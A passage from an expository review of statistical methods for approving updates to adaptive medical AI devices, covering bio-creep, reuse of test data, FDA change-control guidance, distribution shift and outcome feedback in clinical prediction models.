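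The danger of Reset therefore depends on what the maker proposes. It caused a serious decline only when the researchers designed the proposals to produce one. When proposals varied or mostly improved, its expected number of bad approvals never exceeded 0.08 per window. This fits Everson-Stewart and Emerson's finding that bio-creep was rare in most of their simulated drug trials. But a regulator approves the policy before seeing any proposals, so it would need a reason to believe that they will not gradually get worse.

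In the third scenario, the maker retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset that started with only 20 patients. Sensitivity stayed at 57.4% if the original model was never updated, but ended above 95% under every policy that allowed updates.

### What the guarantee costs in speed

Final performance hides the time patients spend with an inferior version. Feng and colleagues therefore also averaged the performance of the version in use over the whole run:

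| Policy | Average sensitivity, growing training data | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Blind | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BABR | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| BAC | 82.5% | 75.3% |

When the training data kept growing, most of the delay came from requiring any test before an update. Reset was 8.2 points behind Blind because it had to wait for enough new cases to show an improvement. The error guarantee widened the gap by another 1.5 points. The policies with this guarantee could catch up because a model that keeps improving will eventually be so much better than the released version that even a strict test detects the difference.

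In the last scenario, each proposal was 4 points better than the version in use on both measures, so waiting did not make the next improvement any larger. The guarantee reduced the improvement about as much as testing itself did. BABR did slightly better than BAC, as intended. According to the paper's text, the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4%, but in its results table both are at about 80% and the difference is in the average over time.

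The guaranteed policies also seem more cautious than necessary. Their limit was 0.2 bad approvals per window, but the expected number never rose above 0.04 in these four scenarios. They could have used some of the remaining allowance to approve good updates sooner.

Some later work tries to recover it. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues transfer the risk set aside for an update to later tests if the update is approved. In a simulation with 15 proposals, most of them beneficial, dividing the risk equally led to two approvals on average, while three versions of their method led to between 4.5 and 5.5. These tests all used the same set of cases, which creates a further risk that the 2019 policies avoid by collecting new cases.

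### When the ranking of versions changes

The guarantees depend on the patients and the data source staying the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with versions whose performance rose and fell in waves over 100 time points. Every proposed version was worse on average than the one in use, so a good policy would have kept the original.

| | Final sensitivity, BAC | Final sensitivity, Fixed | Updates approved by BAC in 50 runs |
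|---|---|---|---|
| No change over time | 71.2% | 71.2% | 1 |
| All versions rise and fall together | 65.1% | 65.2% | 1 |
| Versions rise and fall at opposite times | 63.3% | 77.3% | 41 |

In the second row, both versions became less accurate by the end, but the original was always better. The policy still worked because it depends only on how the versions compare. In the third row, the proposal was sometimes better than the original. The policy tested and approved it during one of those periods, and it was still in use when it became worse than the original.

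Something similar could happen to a hospital's sepsis warning tool. Suppose one version works best in winter, when many patients have influenza, and another works best in summer. A test on winter patients would correctly show that the winter version was better, but the hospital might not install it until spring. Testing on more winter patients would make the result more precise but no more relevant to summer.

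The 14-point difference overstates the average harm because the simulation ended with the original near the top of its wave and the replacement near the bottom. Still, average sensitivity over the whole run was lower with the policy, which was intended to prevent decline, than without any updates (68.7% versus 71.2%).

A bad approval is hard to define in these conditions, because an update that looks like a mistake one month might be the better choice the next. In the journal version of their paper, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) advise makers to check that the ranking of versions is stable before relying on the guarantees. To do this, a maker could keep running all previously proposed versions in the background and track a moving average of their results. Methods designed for changing populations relax the assumption of a stable ranking, but they require assumptions about how fast the population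 can change.

### Expert review between automatic approvals

Feng and colleagues conclude that no policy of this kind can limit errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

A policy that only has to last two years, with one proposal a month, could divide a total risk of 20% among 24 candidates, or about 0.8% each. At the end, the experts could compare the current version with all its predecessors on a large new set of cases, check whether the ranking had changed, and decide whether the policy should start again with a fresh risk allowance. This would limit how long both kinds of accumulated error could grow. The device could still get worse between reviews, so the interval would have to depend on how much harm a bad version could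 do before the next one.

The journal published the paper with comments from other statisticians, including FDA staff (Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues, 2021). In *Rejoinder to Discussions*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed that the policies would need substantial extensions before anyone could know whether they were safe in practice. They maintained their main finding, that a policy can look harmless and still allow bio-creep even if the patients never change.

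### Tests on real data

No study has yet followed one of these policies through a long series of updates to an authorised device. The FDA had not authorised any device that evolved continuously when Feng (2020) tested a later policy in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, so she used old intensive care records and Yelp reviews.

The evidence is better on how often a single update fails to help. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined a common rule that accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current model, even if the same data was used to choose the candidate. The accepted updates were then scored on separate cases. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of them did not improve the model or made it worse. In the collection of 12 clinical tasks, the figure was 20%.

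Small gains were the least reliable. When the original gain was half a percentage point or less, between 38% and 64% of the accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when the gain was above 2 points. Sunaryono's alternative chooses a candidate on one part of the data, judges it on another, and accepts it only if the lower end of the estimated gain exceeds a margin. On the clinical tasks, none of the updates it accepted was a false improvement.

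A strict rule can also block every update. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compared release rules in simulations. In one setting with 32 subgroups, a rule that released a candidate unless it detected harm let a harmful one through in 99.7% of trials, while a proper non-inferiority test did so in 2.6%. But on a public dataset of digits, the strict approach kept the old model in every run because there were too few test cases. One of the rejected updates had improved average accuracy. A medical device with too few test cases would end up with the Fixed policy in practice, whatever its protocol allowed.

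*Adaptive Gait Biofeedback With Participant-Held-Out Modeling and Participant-Specific Updating* (2026) comes closer to a series of updates in real use. The system gave people with chronic ankle instability feedback on their walking, and an unsuccessful session triggered an update to that person's model. Seven people received 27 updates in total. The researchers scored each new model with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of warnings that are correct. On the data used to select them, the new models scored an average of 0.187 higher than the models they replaced. At the next session, the gain was 0.118, and specificity was lower than before. These figures compare each model with its immediate predecessor, as Reset does. With about four updates per person, small losses of specificity could add up without showing in any of the comparisons.

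## Can the same test cases be used for one version after another?

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated approval policies that test each candidate on new patients. IMVARIA reused the 300 patients from an earlier Fibresolve study, and AEGIS scored every candidate on one fixed test set. Reuse avoids paying for new diagnoses, which are expensive, but each use can make the scores a less reliable guide to how the software will do on other patients.

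This can happen even if no test case enters the training data. The reviewers of the wrist-fracture program held back a version because it missed scaphoid fractures. Suppose the developers add scaphoid fractures to the training data, try 20 settings, score each resulting version on the same 2,000 test X-rays and keep the best. Its lead may be partly real, but some of it is luck with those particular X-rays. The next round of development starts from this version and so inherits the luck. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the same point about published research, describing each model as carrying some information about the test set, which newer models inherit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the problem *adaptive overfitting*.

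### The best of 20 equal versions

Take 20 candidate versions that are all correct on exactly 85% of patients in the long run, and score them on 300 cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) = 0.0206, or about 2.1 percentage points.

If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best version will therefore appear to be right about 88.8% of the time, almost 4 percentage points above its true rate.

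Successive versions of a medical device usually make many of the same errors, and this shrinks the inflation. If all 20 versions misread the same difficult X-ray, it lowers all 20 scores equally and gives none of them an advantage. Only cases on which the versions disagree can put one ahead by luck:

| Cases on which any two versions disagree | Apparent advantage of the best of 20 |
|---|---|
| 77 of 300 (independent errors) | 3.8 points |
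| 30 of 300 | 2.4 points |
| 10 of 300 | 1.4 points |

The two versions of Fibresolve disagreed on 10 of 300 patients, as in the last row.

Similarity between versions does not remove the sampling error they share. If the 300 cases happen to be easier than average, every version will score too high for as long as the maker uses them. This matters little when the maker compares two versions, but a lot when a version must meet a fixed floor such as 80% specificity.

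### When each result guides the next version

In the example above, the developers could have built all 20 versions before seeing any scores. The damage can be much greater if they use the scores to build a new version.

In an extreme case, a developer tests 101 programs that guess at random whether an X-ray shows a fracture, on 300 X-rays, half of which show one. The best program will score about 57% by luck. Using only the 101 scores, the developer then keeps every program that scored above 50%, reverses the answers of the others, and combines all 101 by majority vote. Each program now has a slight advantage on these 300 X-rays, and the vote adds the advantages together. The combined program scores about 68% on the test set but is still right only half the time on new patients.

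When a developer keeps each small change that raises the score on the same test cases, some of the accumulated gain is luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a general bound on the resulting error. For *k* versions fixed in advance and *n* test cases, the possible error grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). When each version can depend on earlier results, the bound becomes exponentially worse in *k*.

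### Do heavily used test sets fail in practice?

Repeated use has harmed public benchmarks much less than this theory would suggest. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has a test set of 50,000 images. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on it and probably tried thousands more model versions, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Other researchers later followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one.

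*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found much the same in competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one set of cases and the organisers rank them on another. Any overfitting typically affected accuracy by less than 1%. The main exceptions were competitions with small test sets or poorly divided data.

Many clinical test sets fall into that exception. With 50,000 cases, the best of the 20 equal versions in the earlier example would appear only 0.3 points better than it is, even if the versions' errors were independent. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, which makes overfitting through reuse harder, whereas a diagnostic program often has only two possible answers. A benchmark can also rank models correctly while overstating how good they all are. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between models, but not for showing that a device meets a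 fixed standard.

The 2019 study of model similarity attributes the benchmarks' durability partly to models making the same errors. This reason does apply to medical devices, since retrained versions of one device may be even more alike. But similarity is not always enough to prevent false improvements, which made up a fifth of the updates accepted in Sunaryono's clinical tasks.

### New cases, hidden cases and fewer tests

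The most reliable remedy is a new test set for every version. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for its cost. To keep the scores of *T* versions within ε of their true values, with a total risk of error δ, the maker needs

*n* = *T* × ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

cases in all. For 20 versions, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk, that is about 26,700 cases, or 1,337 per version. If the maker had fixed all 20 versions before the first test, they could share one set of 1,337. The formula is deliberately cautious, so the ratio between these numbers is more useful than the numbers themselves.

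A maker could also have another organisation hold the test cases and run the tests. Developers then cannot look through the X-rays or copy them into the training data by accident. They still learn something from the scores, so a hidden set also becomes less reliable with reuse, but more slowly. Secrecy also complicates clinical review. The radiologist found the scaphoid problem by opening the X-rays that the program got wrong, and with a hidden set someone at the outside organisation would have to do that. If the reviewers tell the developers what they found, the fix needs testing on scaphoid fractures that nobody has used before.

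Limiting the number of tests is easy but removes only part of the inflation. In the first example, testing five candidates instead of 20 reduces it from 3.8 points to 2.4. The developers also have to make more of their choices using the tuning data.

### Revealing less about each result

Instead of testing less often, the maker can reveal less each time. The simplest way is to tell developers only whether a version passed.

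Telling the developers only whether each version passed limits how many different versions they might end up testing. There is one first version, but the second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Over *T* tests, the total is 2ᵀ − 1. For 20 tests this is about a million, but the formula above depends only on the logarithm of the total, so a shared test set of about 3,500 cases would be enough to cover them all. That is almost three times as many cases as for versions fixed in advance, but about an eighth as many as using new cases for every test. If the developers saw the exact number of correct answers, each test could lead to thousands of possible next versions instead of two.

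Machine-learning competitions need to publish scores, so Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a compromise in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. This hides small lucky gains, so entrants cannot build on them. They report that the method withstood deliberate attacks and worked well on real Kaggle entries.

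The Ladder also needs many test cases. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number needed grows with 1/ε³, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. The number needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A company would have a similar problem if its product teams each submitted versions to the same test set.

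The third way to reveal less is to add random noise. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, based their *reusable holdout* on differential privacy, a technique for answering questions about a dataset while revealing very little about any one record. Their procedure, Thresholdout, compares a version's scores on the training and test data:

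1. If the two scores are close, the developer gets the training score back and learns almost nothing about the test cases.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself slightly randomised, the developer gets the test score with noise added.
3. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the test set is spent.

A developer who is not overfitting can therefore ask many questions with few test cases. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses that the method can handle grows with the square of the number of test cases.

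Researchers at FDA adapted this idea to medical software. In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (2018), Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk studied overfitting to a fixed test set when developers keep adding new cases to the training data. In a 2021 paper with Yu-Ping Wang, they extended Thresholdout to ROC-AUC. FDA's imaging and software research division, DIDSR, has made the code public as *ThresholdoutAUC*.

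Feng and colleagues concluded in 2022 that, in many applications, noise-based methods need either a prohibitively large test set or a very large amount of noise. With a test set of 300 patients, the noise could easily hide the difference between two versions.

### A procedure for small test sets

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng and colleagues therefore based their method on pass-or-fail answers. They aimed to keep the chance of approving even one unacceptable update, over the whole series, below a fixed limit, which they set at 10%.

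The crudest way is to divide the 10% equally among all the versions that developers might test. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible versions, so each is allowed a risk of only about three in a million, and few useful updates could pass. The researchers found three ways to relax this limit without giving up the guarantee.

The first is the transfer of risk from approved updates to later tests. In the simulations, 80% of an approved update's share of the risk went to the next test. If that one failed, the test after it received 80% of what remained, and so on. This is safe because the guarantee limits only the chance that the series contains any error at all. If the approved update was acceptable, the procedure has made no error and its risk is still available. If it was unacceptable, the series already contains an error, so another would not affect the guarantee.

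The second procedure accounts for similarity between updates. When several updates in a row have failed, the next is often almost the same model as the one before it. Testing it nearly repeats the previous test and adds little chance of a model passing by luck, so the procedure can set an easier threshold.

In the third, developers write down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they never saw a test result, including which data they would use and how they would choose the settings. The procedure builds these hypothetical models alongside the real ones and keeps their results secret. The more closely a real update resembles its hypothetical version, the easier it is to approve. Developers can depart from the plan without losing the guarantee. A modification protocol must already describe retraining, so a maker with a PCCP would have much of this plan written.

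All three versions of the procedure need only the models that developers actually propose, not the thousands they might have proposed. The guarantee assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the device is intended for, and that the developers learn only whether each model passed or failed.

### What the procedure did in experiments

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested them all on the same 100 cases, and continued in the same direction whenever one passed. An ordinary test at the 10% level approved at least one inferior model in 75% of the runs. By the end, the test indicated that ROC-AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The new procedures kept the rate of wrong approvals to the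 intended 10%.

A second simulation measured how many good updates the procedures approved. A developer retrained a model as new cases arrived and tested the new versions on 800 cases. The procedure with the written plan approved the most updates and ended with a ROC-AUC of 0.80. The procedure that divided the risk equally approved the fewest and ended with 0.75.

The researchers then used real intensive care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first model on only 40 admissions and tested 15 updates on 500 others. An update had to improve ROC-AUC and keep the average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order as before, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then slowed down. The experiment used old records and an unusually weak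 initial model, so it is limited evidence about small updates to a mature device.

Pass-or-fail answers also don't tell doctors how well the current version performs, which they need to know. In its January 2025 webinar, FDA recommended that labelling include a summary of current performance after each update. If that summary comes from the reused test set, the developers can read it too. Feng and colleagues partly solved this by raising the required improvement over the original by 0.01 after each approval, so that a pass certified a minimum gain without revealing the score. They leave the release of fuller results, such as confidence intervals, to later work. A maker could also take the published figures from separate patients.

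### What FDA asks of makers

Four of the six researchers on the 2022 paper worked at FDA, although the paper does not represent the agency's official views. It came out of a project that began in December 2020. According to the project's web page, FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, using a new test set for each change may be impractical when changes are minor or come quickly, and one of the project's goals is to reuse "a central benchmark dataset".

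The guidance on PCCPs does not adopt any of these methods. FDA expects makers to collect new data to support changes, and asks how newer cases will supplement or replace older ones. It also asks what will keep the test set *sequestered*, or out of developers' reach, during retraining. If a maker plans to use a test set several times, FDA asks what will prevent the maker from "learning substantial information about the test data set and results". The guidance sets no maximum number of uses and does not require a statistical correction.

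A maker could use any of the remedies above. FDA's separate guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images has a section on reusing test data. According to the Digital Medicine Society's summary, the agency's expectations there include firewalls and audit trails. These controls limit who can see the cases, but they do not correct for what developers learn from the test results legitimately reported to them.

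Nobody at the January 2025 webinar discussed reusing test cases, although Nicholas Petrick, one of the paper's co-authors, was on the panel. At an April 2023 webinar, his colleague and co-author Berkman Sahiner told a manufacturer that automatic updates were possible but would "probably require a higher bar", with more evidence that performance would not deteriorate unintentionally. For a device that tests itself every month on the same patients' data, that evidence would have to include a plan for reusing those data.

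### Fibresolve and AEGIS

Fibresolve's sensitivity is measured on only the 83 patients in the cohort who have IPF. Versions 1 and 2 disagreed on five of them. If IMVARIA tested 20 equally good candidates that differed from one another by that much, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.5 percentage points more sensitive than it was, almost exactly the gain that version 2 showed. The published comparison is less affected because it involves a single candidate. But the plan allows further updates, and IMVARIA now knows how two versions performed on these patients, including the subgroups in which they performed poorly.

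Chance results on just three patients could also decide whether a later version passes. A candidate must find 33 of the 83 to meet the sensitivity floor, and with enough attempts, one that would normally find 30 could reach 33 by chance. IMVARIA could build a new test set for later versions from some of the patients in its required post-launch study if it kept them out of development.

AEGIS reuses its test set far more often, but in one respect more safely. In the sepsis experiment, the software retrained the model the same way each round and added every batch of data regardless of the decision, so the test results did not influence the next candidate. A statistical correction would have to cover only the 11 versions tested, not the 2,047 that could have arisen if a developer had reacted to each pass or fail.

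Luck could affect the tumour experiment more, because a candidate had to beat the last approved score, so the approved version always had the highest score so far. If all 12 versions had been equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.9 across patients, the highest-scoring one would have appeared about 0.011 better than it was. That is a large share of the 0.016 by which round 7 beat round 6.

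In a real product, engineers would revise the retraining procedure over the years. If the people who train the model can see the record that AEGIS keeps for auditors, they can adjust the procedure until the scores improve, which removes the protection that a fixed procedure provides. The maker could give the full record to its quality staff and tell the developers only whether each version passed.

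## What happens when patients, practice or diagnoses change?

Even if a maker tests every version on new cases, those cases come from past patients. The scores apply to future patients only if hospitals keep seeing the same kinds of cases and the measurements keep meaning the same thing. Hospitals change in both respects. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, a study of intensive care records, lists new clinical protocols, seasons, human behaviour and recording errors among the causes of such changes.

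### New patients and new meanings

A diagnostic model estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of a diagnosis or outcome *Y* given the measurements *X* that reach the software. In *covariate shift*, the mix of measurements P(*X*) changes but P(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. In *concept drift*, P(*Y* | *X*) changes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some researchers call these "virtual" and "real" drift.

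As an example of covariate shift, suppose the wrist-fracture program reads 94% of X-rays correctly in patients under 65 but only 84% in older patients, whose thinner bones make fractures harder to see. If 80% of the test patients are under 65, the program is right 92% of the time in testing. At a hospital where 60% of patients are 65 or older, it is right 88% of the time, even though the program and the way fractures look at each age are the same.

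*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case of concept drift, using admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020. Diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) became less common over this period, so a model trained on the earliest admissions increasingly overestimated the risk of a diagnosis. Patients may have been healthier or doctors may have diagnosed differently, but the model's predictions needed lowering either way.

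### What the inputs can reveal

A maker can detect the change in patients' ages without knowing who had a fracture, using the kind of comparison that the AEGIS drift detector makes. Concept drift is harder to detect. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that, without outcomes, a maker can detect it only if it also changes the inputs.

Suppose two hospitals have patients with identical measurements, so a sepsis program gives the same warnings at both. One hospital has begun giving preventive antibiotics, so fewer of its patients develop sepsis. Any calculation that uses only measurements and warnings must give both hospitals the same accuracy, and it will be wrong for at least one of them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that no method can estimate accuracy without outcomes unless it assumes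 something about the kind of change.

Conversely, a visible change in the inputs may be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray models in ways that don't affect the result of the final layer. All 18 outputs stayed the same to at least 12 decimal places. A monitor based on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one based on the outputs raised none. When the researchers changed the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The internal monitor predicted the damage to the models' probability estimates no better than guessing the average damage. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but not evidence that the released version has become less accurate.

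### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

If the maker assumes covariate shift, it can reweight its old test results without collecting new diagnoses. The 88% above was calculated this way, from the program's accuracy in each age group in the test set and the ages of the new patients.

With dozens of measurements, there are too many groups to count. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* instead trains a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones. The method gives more weight to old cases that resemble new ones, then uses the weighted cases to correct the original model's confidence. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) reports that it beat the alternatives on more than 900 combinations of model and dataset from the US census, but warns that it may fail under concept drift.

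Reweighting can fail for a more mundane reason. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less or because a database fault records zeros. The researchers simulated both and measured the error in the estimated F1 score:

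| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight old cases | Assume a recording fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database recorded zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption about the cause of the change was correct. When that assumption was wrong, the method was less accurate than ignoring the change. A hospital would face the same problem if a broken laboratory connection caused missing blood tests to be recorded as normal, because patients would appear healthier in the records.

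Other methods use the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy without any diagnoses. The wrist-fracture program flagged 30 of the 100 X-rays in the first example. If its average confidence in those answers is 60%, about 18 should be real fractures. If its average confidence in the 70 cleared X-rays is 97%, about two of them should be missed fractures. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 18 out of 20, or 90%. The calculation works only if the program is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence, for example, are right 60% of the time.

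*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on three large collections of chest X-rays. Some of the methods first use labelled cases to correct for overconfidence. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection that supplied the training data, and by about 5 points on images from the other collections.

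The researchers also deliberately added white bars to X-rays so that the model learned to associate the bars with fluid around the lungs, then increased the share of X-rays in which the bars were misleading. The methods detected the resulting decline in the model's performance but underestimated it. All of the methods performed poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was.

The wrist-fracture program's flags can become less reliable even when fractures look the same. At a clinic where only 5% of patients have fractures instead of 20%, 2,000 X-rays include 100 fractures. With 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the program flags 90 of them and raises 285 false alarms, so only 24% of its flags are correct. A maker that still used the old figure of 60% would estimate that the 375 flags included 225 real fractures instead of 90.

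In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct a model's confidence separately for each diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. Their tests included skin lesions from seven institutions that had supplied no training data and brain scans from 12 unfamiliar scanners. In three classification tasks, two of which used everyday photographs, the separate corrections reduced the average error in estimated sensitivity from 20.4 percentage points to 15.0. Combining several confidence measures reduced it further. An error of 15 points is larger than the 10-point margin in the Fibresolve test, so an estimate that far off could not establish that an update is "no worse", but it could still help a maker decide where to collect diagnoses first.

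### Late, missing and disputed outcomes

Collecting outcomes avoids these assumptions, but the outcomes may take a long time to arrive. A program that predicts readmission within 30 days cannot be fully scored for at least a month. In the Fibresolve cohort, the median time to a final diagnosis was 213 days, so a monthly update would go out long before most of that month's patients had a reference diagnosis.

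Doctors test only some patients, so some outcomes are never recorded. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine a correction for this with the reweighting for a new hospital. If doctors test a quarter of the patients with a certain set of measurements, each tested patient counts four times. If such patients are also twice as common at the new hospital, each tested patient counts eight times. The full method adds a model of the expected errors to make the estimate more stable. In experiments with intensive care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected only one of the two problems.

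The correction depends on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded measurements, it is effectively random who gets tested.
- The measurements have the same relationship to the outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.
- The new hospital has no kind of patient that is absent, or almost absent, from the old data.

The data cannot confirm the first two assumptions. The first fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill in a way that the record does not capture, and the second fails if there is concept drift.

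Even complete outcomes depend on who defines them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
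| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a hospital switched from Sepsis-3 to the Adult Sepsis Event, the model would immediately seem 0.04 worse. As in the ventilator example, an automatic check would have to detect that the source of the correct answers had changed. None of these definitions is a perfect reference standard. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* acknowledges that Sepsis-3 criteria do not always agree with doctors who review the full record.

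### When the software changes the outcome

A useful warning makes its own prediction look wrong. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the software flags 80 of them. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 40 of the cases. The records then look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for sepsis | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Sepsis in the records | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |

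The 40 successes are left out of the sensitivity calculation and counted as false alarms. If the software also flagged 80 patients who were never in danger, half of its 160 warnings were justified, but only a quarter appear justified in the records.

Better treatment lowers the recorded sensitivity further. If doctors prevented 43 cases instead of 40, it would be 37 out of 57, or 64.9%, just below the 65% at which AEGIS raises an alarm about the released version. Warnings can also inflate the recorded sensitivity if they lead doctors to test more thoroughly and record mild cases they would otherwise have missed.

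The records can also make a worse candidate look better than the released version. An extreme example is a candidate that flags only the 40 patients who developed sepsis despite treatment. On the records, it matches the released version's sensitivity of 67% and raises 120 fewer false alarms, so it would easily pass a test of both measures. In use, it would warn doctors about only 40 of the next 100 patients who would develop sepsis without treatment. Retraining makes a model more like this candidate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that a model trained on successfully treated patients can underestimate the risk for future patients who do not get the treatment.

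Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its predictions. This works before the software is in use. Afterwards, a hospital could withhold the warnings for a random group of patients and measure sensitivity in that group, but few doctors would accept this for sepsis if they believed the warnings saved lives. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) shows that ordinary accuracy measures are biased unless they account for how predictions affect treatment. A statistical correction must estimate what would have happened without the warning, which requires good records of why doctors treated each patient.

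### Learning how strict to be

Even a maker that can get reliable outcomes has to decide how quickly to approve updates. A strict policy suits a stable hospital with an unreliable developer, while a fast one suits a developer whose updates usually help. In the 2019 simulations, policies that assumed stable conditions could approve a version during a good period and keep it during a bad one. Feng therefore proposed *learning to approve*, a procedure that learns how strict to be. A version of the procedure appeared at a conference in 2021, and FDA lists it among the publications of its joint project with her.

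The procedure runs several approval strategies side by side. They range from approving every update immediately to approving none, and differ in how far they trust the developer and how far they expect past performance to continue. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer proposes a new version.
2. Each strategy divides its trust among the available versions. It can also put some trust in *abstaining*, which means giving no prediction and leaving the patient to a human expert or further tests.
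3. The procedure combines the strategies' choices, giving more weight to those that have done well, and puts the resulting blend of versions into use.
4. A new batch of patients with known outcomes arrives, and the procedure adjusts the weights.

The adjustment multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where the loss measures how badly the strategy's choices performed and λ sets the speed of learning. In Feng's simulations, λ averaged 1.6. At that speed, if one strategy's loss is 0.2 higher than another's in every round, its weight falls to 4% of the other's after ten rounds.

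Abstaining counts as a fixed loss, δ. The procedure guarantees that the expected average loss over the whole period, including abstentions, is at most δ plus a margin. It can try risky strategies because it can go back to abstaining when they fail. Keeping the original version does not guarantee this limit, because that version may also get worse.

The guarantee assumes that conditions do not change too fast. The maker must set a limit on how much any version's expected loss can rise from recent rounds to the next. In the simulations, this limit was as large as the loss assigned to abstaining. Gradual changes in patients would probably fit within such a limit, but a new epidemic might not. The procedure also needs a random sample of current patients with correct outcomes in every round. The simulations used 3,750 patients in total, 75 in each of 50 rounds.

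Feng simulated four situations, including one in which conditions changed whenever an update passed a standard significance test. No fixed strategy was best in all four. The procedure with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of the four main fixed strategies in every situation.

She then used ten years of intensive care records to predict deaths in hospital, with a model that a simulated developer retrained every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, and learning to approve gave about 0.08 as it gradually shifted its weight towards approving every update. This was an easy test because conditions changed slowly in these records, partly because the database shifts dates to protect patients' privacy. The model that predicted Yelp ratings deteriorated more. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars when it was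 never updated. Repeated significance tests did best on the Yelp data, and Feng's procedure came close.

This procedure would not be enough for a medical device. It controls a single measure of loss, so it could trade sensitivity for specificity. It also produces a changing blend of versions that abstains at random, so two patients with identical measurements might not both get a prediction. The wrist-fracture team examined and approved a single candidate version, which reviewers could not do with a changing blend.

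### Correcting the risk after each outcome

The COPD study took a more limited approach. Feng and colleagues kept the original model and continually adjusted its risk estimates, a process called *recalibration*. If the model gives a patient a score *s*, the corrected risk is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* − *b* × *s*)).

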